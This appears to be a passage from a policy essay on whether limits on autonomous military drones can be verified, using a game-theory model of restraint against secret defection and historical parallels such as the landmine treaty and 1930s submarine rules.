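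Limits are also harder to enforce on small drones than on large aircraft. The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export agreement among 35 governments, covers systems that can carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 300 kilometers. A small attack drone falls far below that threshold and is easy to hide, as Operation Spiderweb showed. Caps on numbers would make more sense for large aircraft like the YFQ-44A, which are harder to hide because they need runways and hangars.

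### Reports of incidents

Reports from victims, journalists and campaigners have helped enforce other treaties. Gubrud and Altmann describe a monitor run by nongovernmental organizations as the de facto verifier of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. A mine injury is good evidence that someone laid a mine, but a drone injury doesn't show whether a person or a machine chose the target.

Public databases can also repeat errors. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone hit the gas station. According to Hindustan Times, it missed and hit an apartment building. An investigator who used the summary to judge how accurately the software found propane tanks would get the wrong answer.

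Armies know more about their own mistakes than outsiders do. The final report of the 2026 REAIM summit recommended that militaries document their decisions when they use automated weapons, according to Heise's *Artificial Intelligence*. Officers may leave out what embarrasses them, so these records are most useful alongside outside reports. Inspectors could use a villager's account of an explosion to work out which sealed file to request. If the army had no file for that attack, the inspectors would know its records were incomplete.

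### When does restraint pay?

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have each promised that people will approve every attack. Each can keep the promise or defect by secretly letting its drones choose targets. The payoffs in the table are invented, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

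If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by defecting. A therefore does better to defect whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both defect and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

A penalty can make restraint the better choice. If others detect a lone defection with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*, defecting against a restrained rival is worth 4 − *pF* on average, so restraint is better only if *pF* is greater than 1. The penalty must exceed 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 if the chance is 10%, as might be realistic for a drone like the Kargu-2. A penalty of 10 is far larger than anything else at stake in the example. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, want sealed records and inspections to raise the risks of cheating above its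 uncertain military gains.

The penalty may also have to apply when both sides cheat. If it does, restraint is the better choice under the same condition, because cheating again gains 1. But the usual punishment for breaking an arms agreement is that the other side stops complying too, which leaves both sides with a payoff of 2.

Accidents can partly replace a penalty. Suppose autonomous drones kill enough friendly troops and allied civilians to cut the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 2.5. Mutual restraint is then stable, because a state whose rival restrains gets 3 by restraining and only 2.5 by defecting. But mutual defection is also stable, because a state whose rival defects still gets 2 by defecting and only 1 by restraining.

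Each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint gives A an average of 1 + 2*q* and defecting gives 2 + 0.5*q*, so restraint is better only if *q* is more than two thirds. Verification can give A that confidence, which makes it useful even if nobody punishes violations. Altmann warns that without verification, even honest governments would have reason to keep forbidden weapons in secret.

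The result depends on accidents doing less damage when both sides defect. If accidents also lowered each side's payoff by 1.5 in that case, mutual defection would be worth only 0.5, and a state would do better to show restraint even if its rival did not, because the weapons would be too unreliable to be worth using. But as AI improves, accidents will become rarer and the lone defector's payoff will move back toward 4. More accurate weapons may spare some civilians but also make a ban harder to keep.

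A state that expects to win an arms race may not want a limit. President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI. A government that expected to dominate might assign a payoff of 3.5 to a race and 3 to mutual restraint.

### Lasers, landmines and submarines

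States have kept some limits that nobody verifies. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Gubrud and Altmann point out that it has no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect it. States probably gain little from cheating, because their armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and because they agreed to the ban before their armies had come to depend on blinding weapons.

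The 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines required countries to give up more, because mines are a cheap way to slow an invading army. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines on their borders, and all five left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Better inspections would not have kept them in, because they left openly, with the required six months' notice. The treaty had bound them to a limit that Russia, their neighbor, had never accepted. The treaty doesn't let a country leave in the middle of a war, and in 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

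The submarine rules of the 1930s are the closest parallel to human approval for drones. The main naval powers agreed that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the people on board were in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Any submarine was able to follow or break this rule, so compliance depended on the captain's orders. To follow it, the captain normally had to surface, which gave up concealment and exposed a fragile boat to gunfire.

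Germany accepted the rules in 1936. A German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning on September 3, 1939, the day Britain entered the war, and Germany soon abandoned the restrictions. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. These violations were widely known, but after the war the Nuremberg tribunal declined to base the sentence of Karl Dönitz, the German submarine commander, on Germany's violations, partly because the British and Americans had done similar things. In the terms of the example, *p* was close to 1 and *F* was close to 0.

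A rule that jammed drones must turn back resembles the submarine rules, since it denies an army an advantage when the army most wants it. Verification alone would not keep armies from breaking such a rule in a desperate war. Limits on when a ship's missile-defense gun may fire automatically are more like the laser ban, because crews lose little by obeying them.

Wan and colleagues are more hopeful about treaties that the great powers refuse to join. In 2007 a group of states moved talks on cluster munitions out of the CCW and negotiated a ban under a two-year deadline, with no state able to veto it. The ban has 111 signatories. States could try the same for autonomous weapons. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban damaged the reputations of those who use cluster munitions, but they don't measure the damage, and they acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons openly.

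### Armed groups and commercial parts

The law of war binds armed groups as well as states, but a militia is unlikely to let inspectors collect hashes from its drones. It may also care less about accidents. UNIDIR's commentary predicted that the first users of autonomous weapons would be those willing to try very imperfect ones with little concern for bystanders. The presence of Kargu-2 drones in Libya violated a UN arms embargo, a binding rule about physical objects, which are much easier to detect than software.

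The parts are cheap and have ordinary uses. The Zaporizhzhia drones used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that starts at $249 and is sold to students and startups. Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell these computers in Russia, but Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that they are available through resale. If Russia can get them despite sanctions, many armed groups probably can too. Neither the missile agreement nor the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

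Wassenaar's members could add targeting software to their control lists. This might deter established companies, such as the Ukrainian firm that sells a target-lock module, priced from $150, for other makers' drones, but it would do little to stop people copying and sharing software. Restrictions on explosives and detonators, which have fewer civilian uses than small computers, are likely to hinder armed groups more.

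### A captain under fire

An army also has to make its own officers follow its limits. Suppose enemy infantry are ten minutes from a captain's position and jamming has cut the links to eight drones. The rules require the drones to return, but another setting would let them search for soldiers in front of the line. If someone reported the captain for using that setting, a court-martial might follow in a year, but the colonel who should make the report also wants the position held. A captain who expects to die that day may also care little about a penalty that would worry a defense ministry.

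This pressure is routine in Ukraine. Sizov reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyzes combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says operators often lose the signal before impact. Jamming is one cause. Drone design is another, since a steep dive alone can break a satellite link. More drones therefore rely on onboard guidance at the end of an attack, and Ukraine's defense ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

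McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will lead drones to replace humans completely in targeting. Zhluktenko says the systems now at the front still rely considerably on people, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the reported "Terminator mode" test. But once a drone can recognize and follow a vehicle by itself, letting it choose the vehicle may take only a software change.

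An army can take that choice away from the captain. It could keep autonomous modes off the drones it sends to the front, or require officers to use a code from a higher headquarters and record each use. A supplier's contract terms would add little, since the supplier usually can't see what happens on a classified network. Headquarters also come under pressure. Israel's military reportedly relaxed its two-source rule at the start of the war in Gaza.

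Better links would reduce the temptation. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. Both armies can also have nearby drones relay one another's signals. With eight cable drones, the captain could approve each attack and still defend the position. But the cable limits how far a drone can fly and sometimes snags, so the captain would still face the same choice for distant targets.
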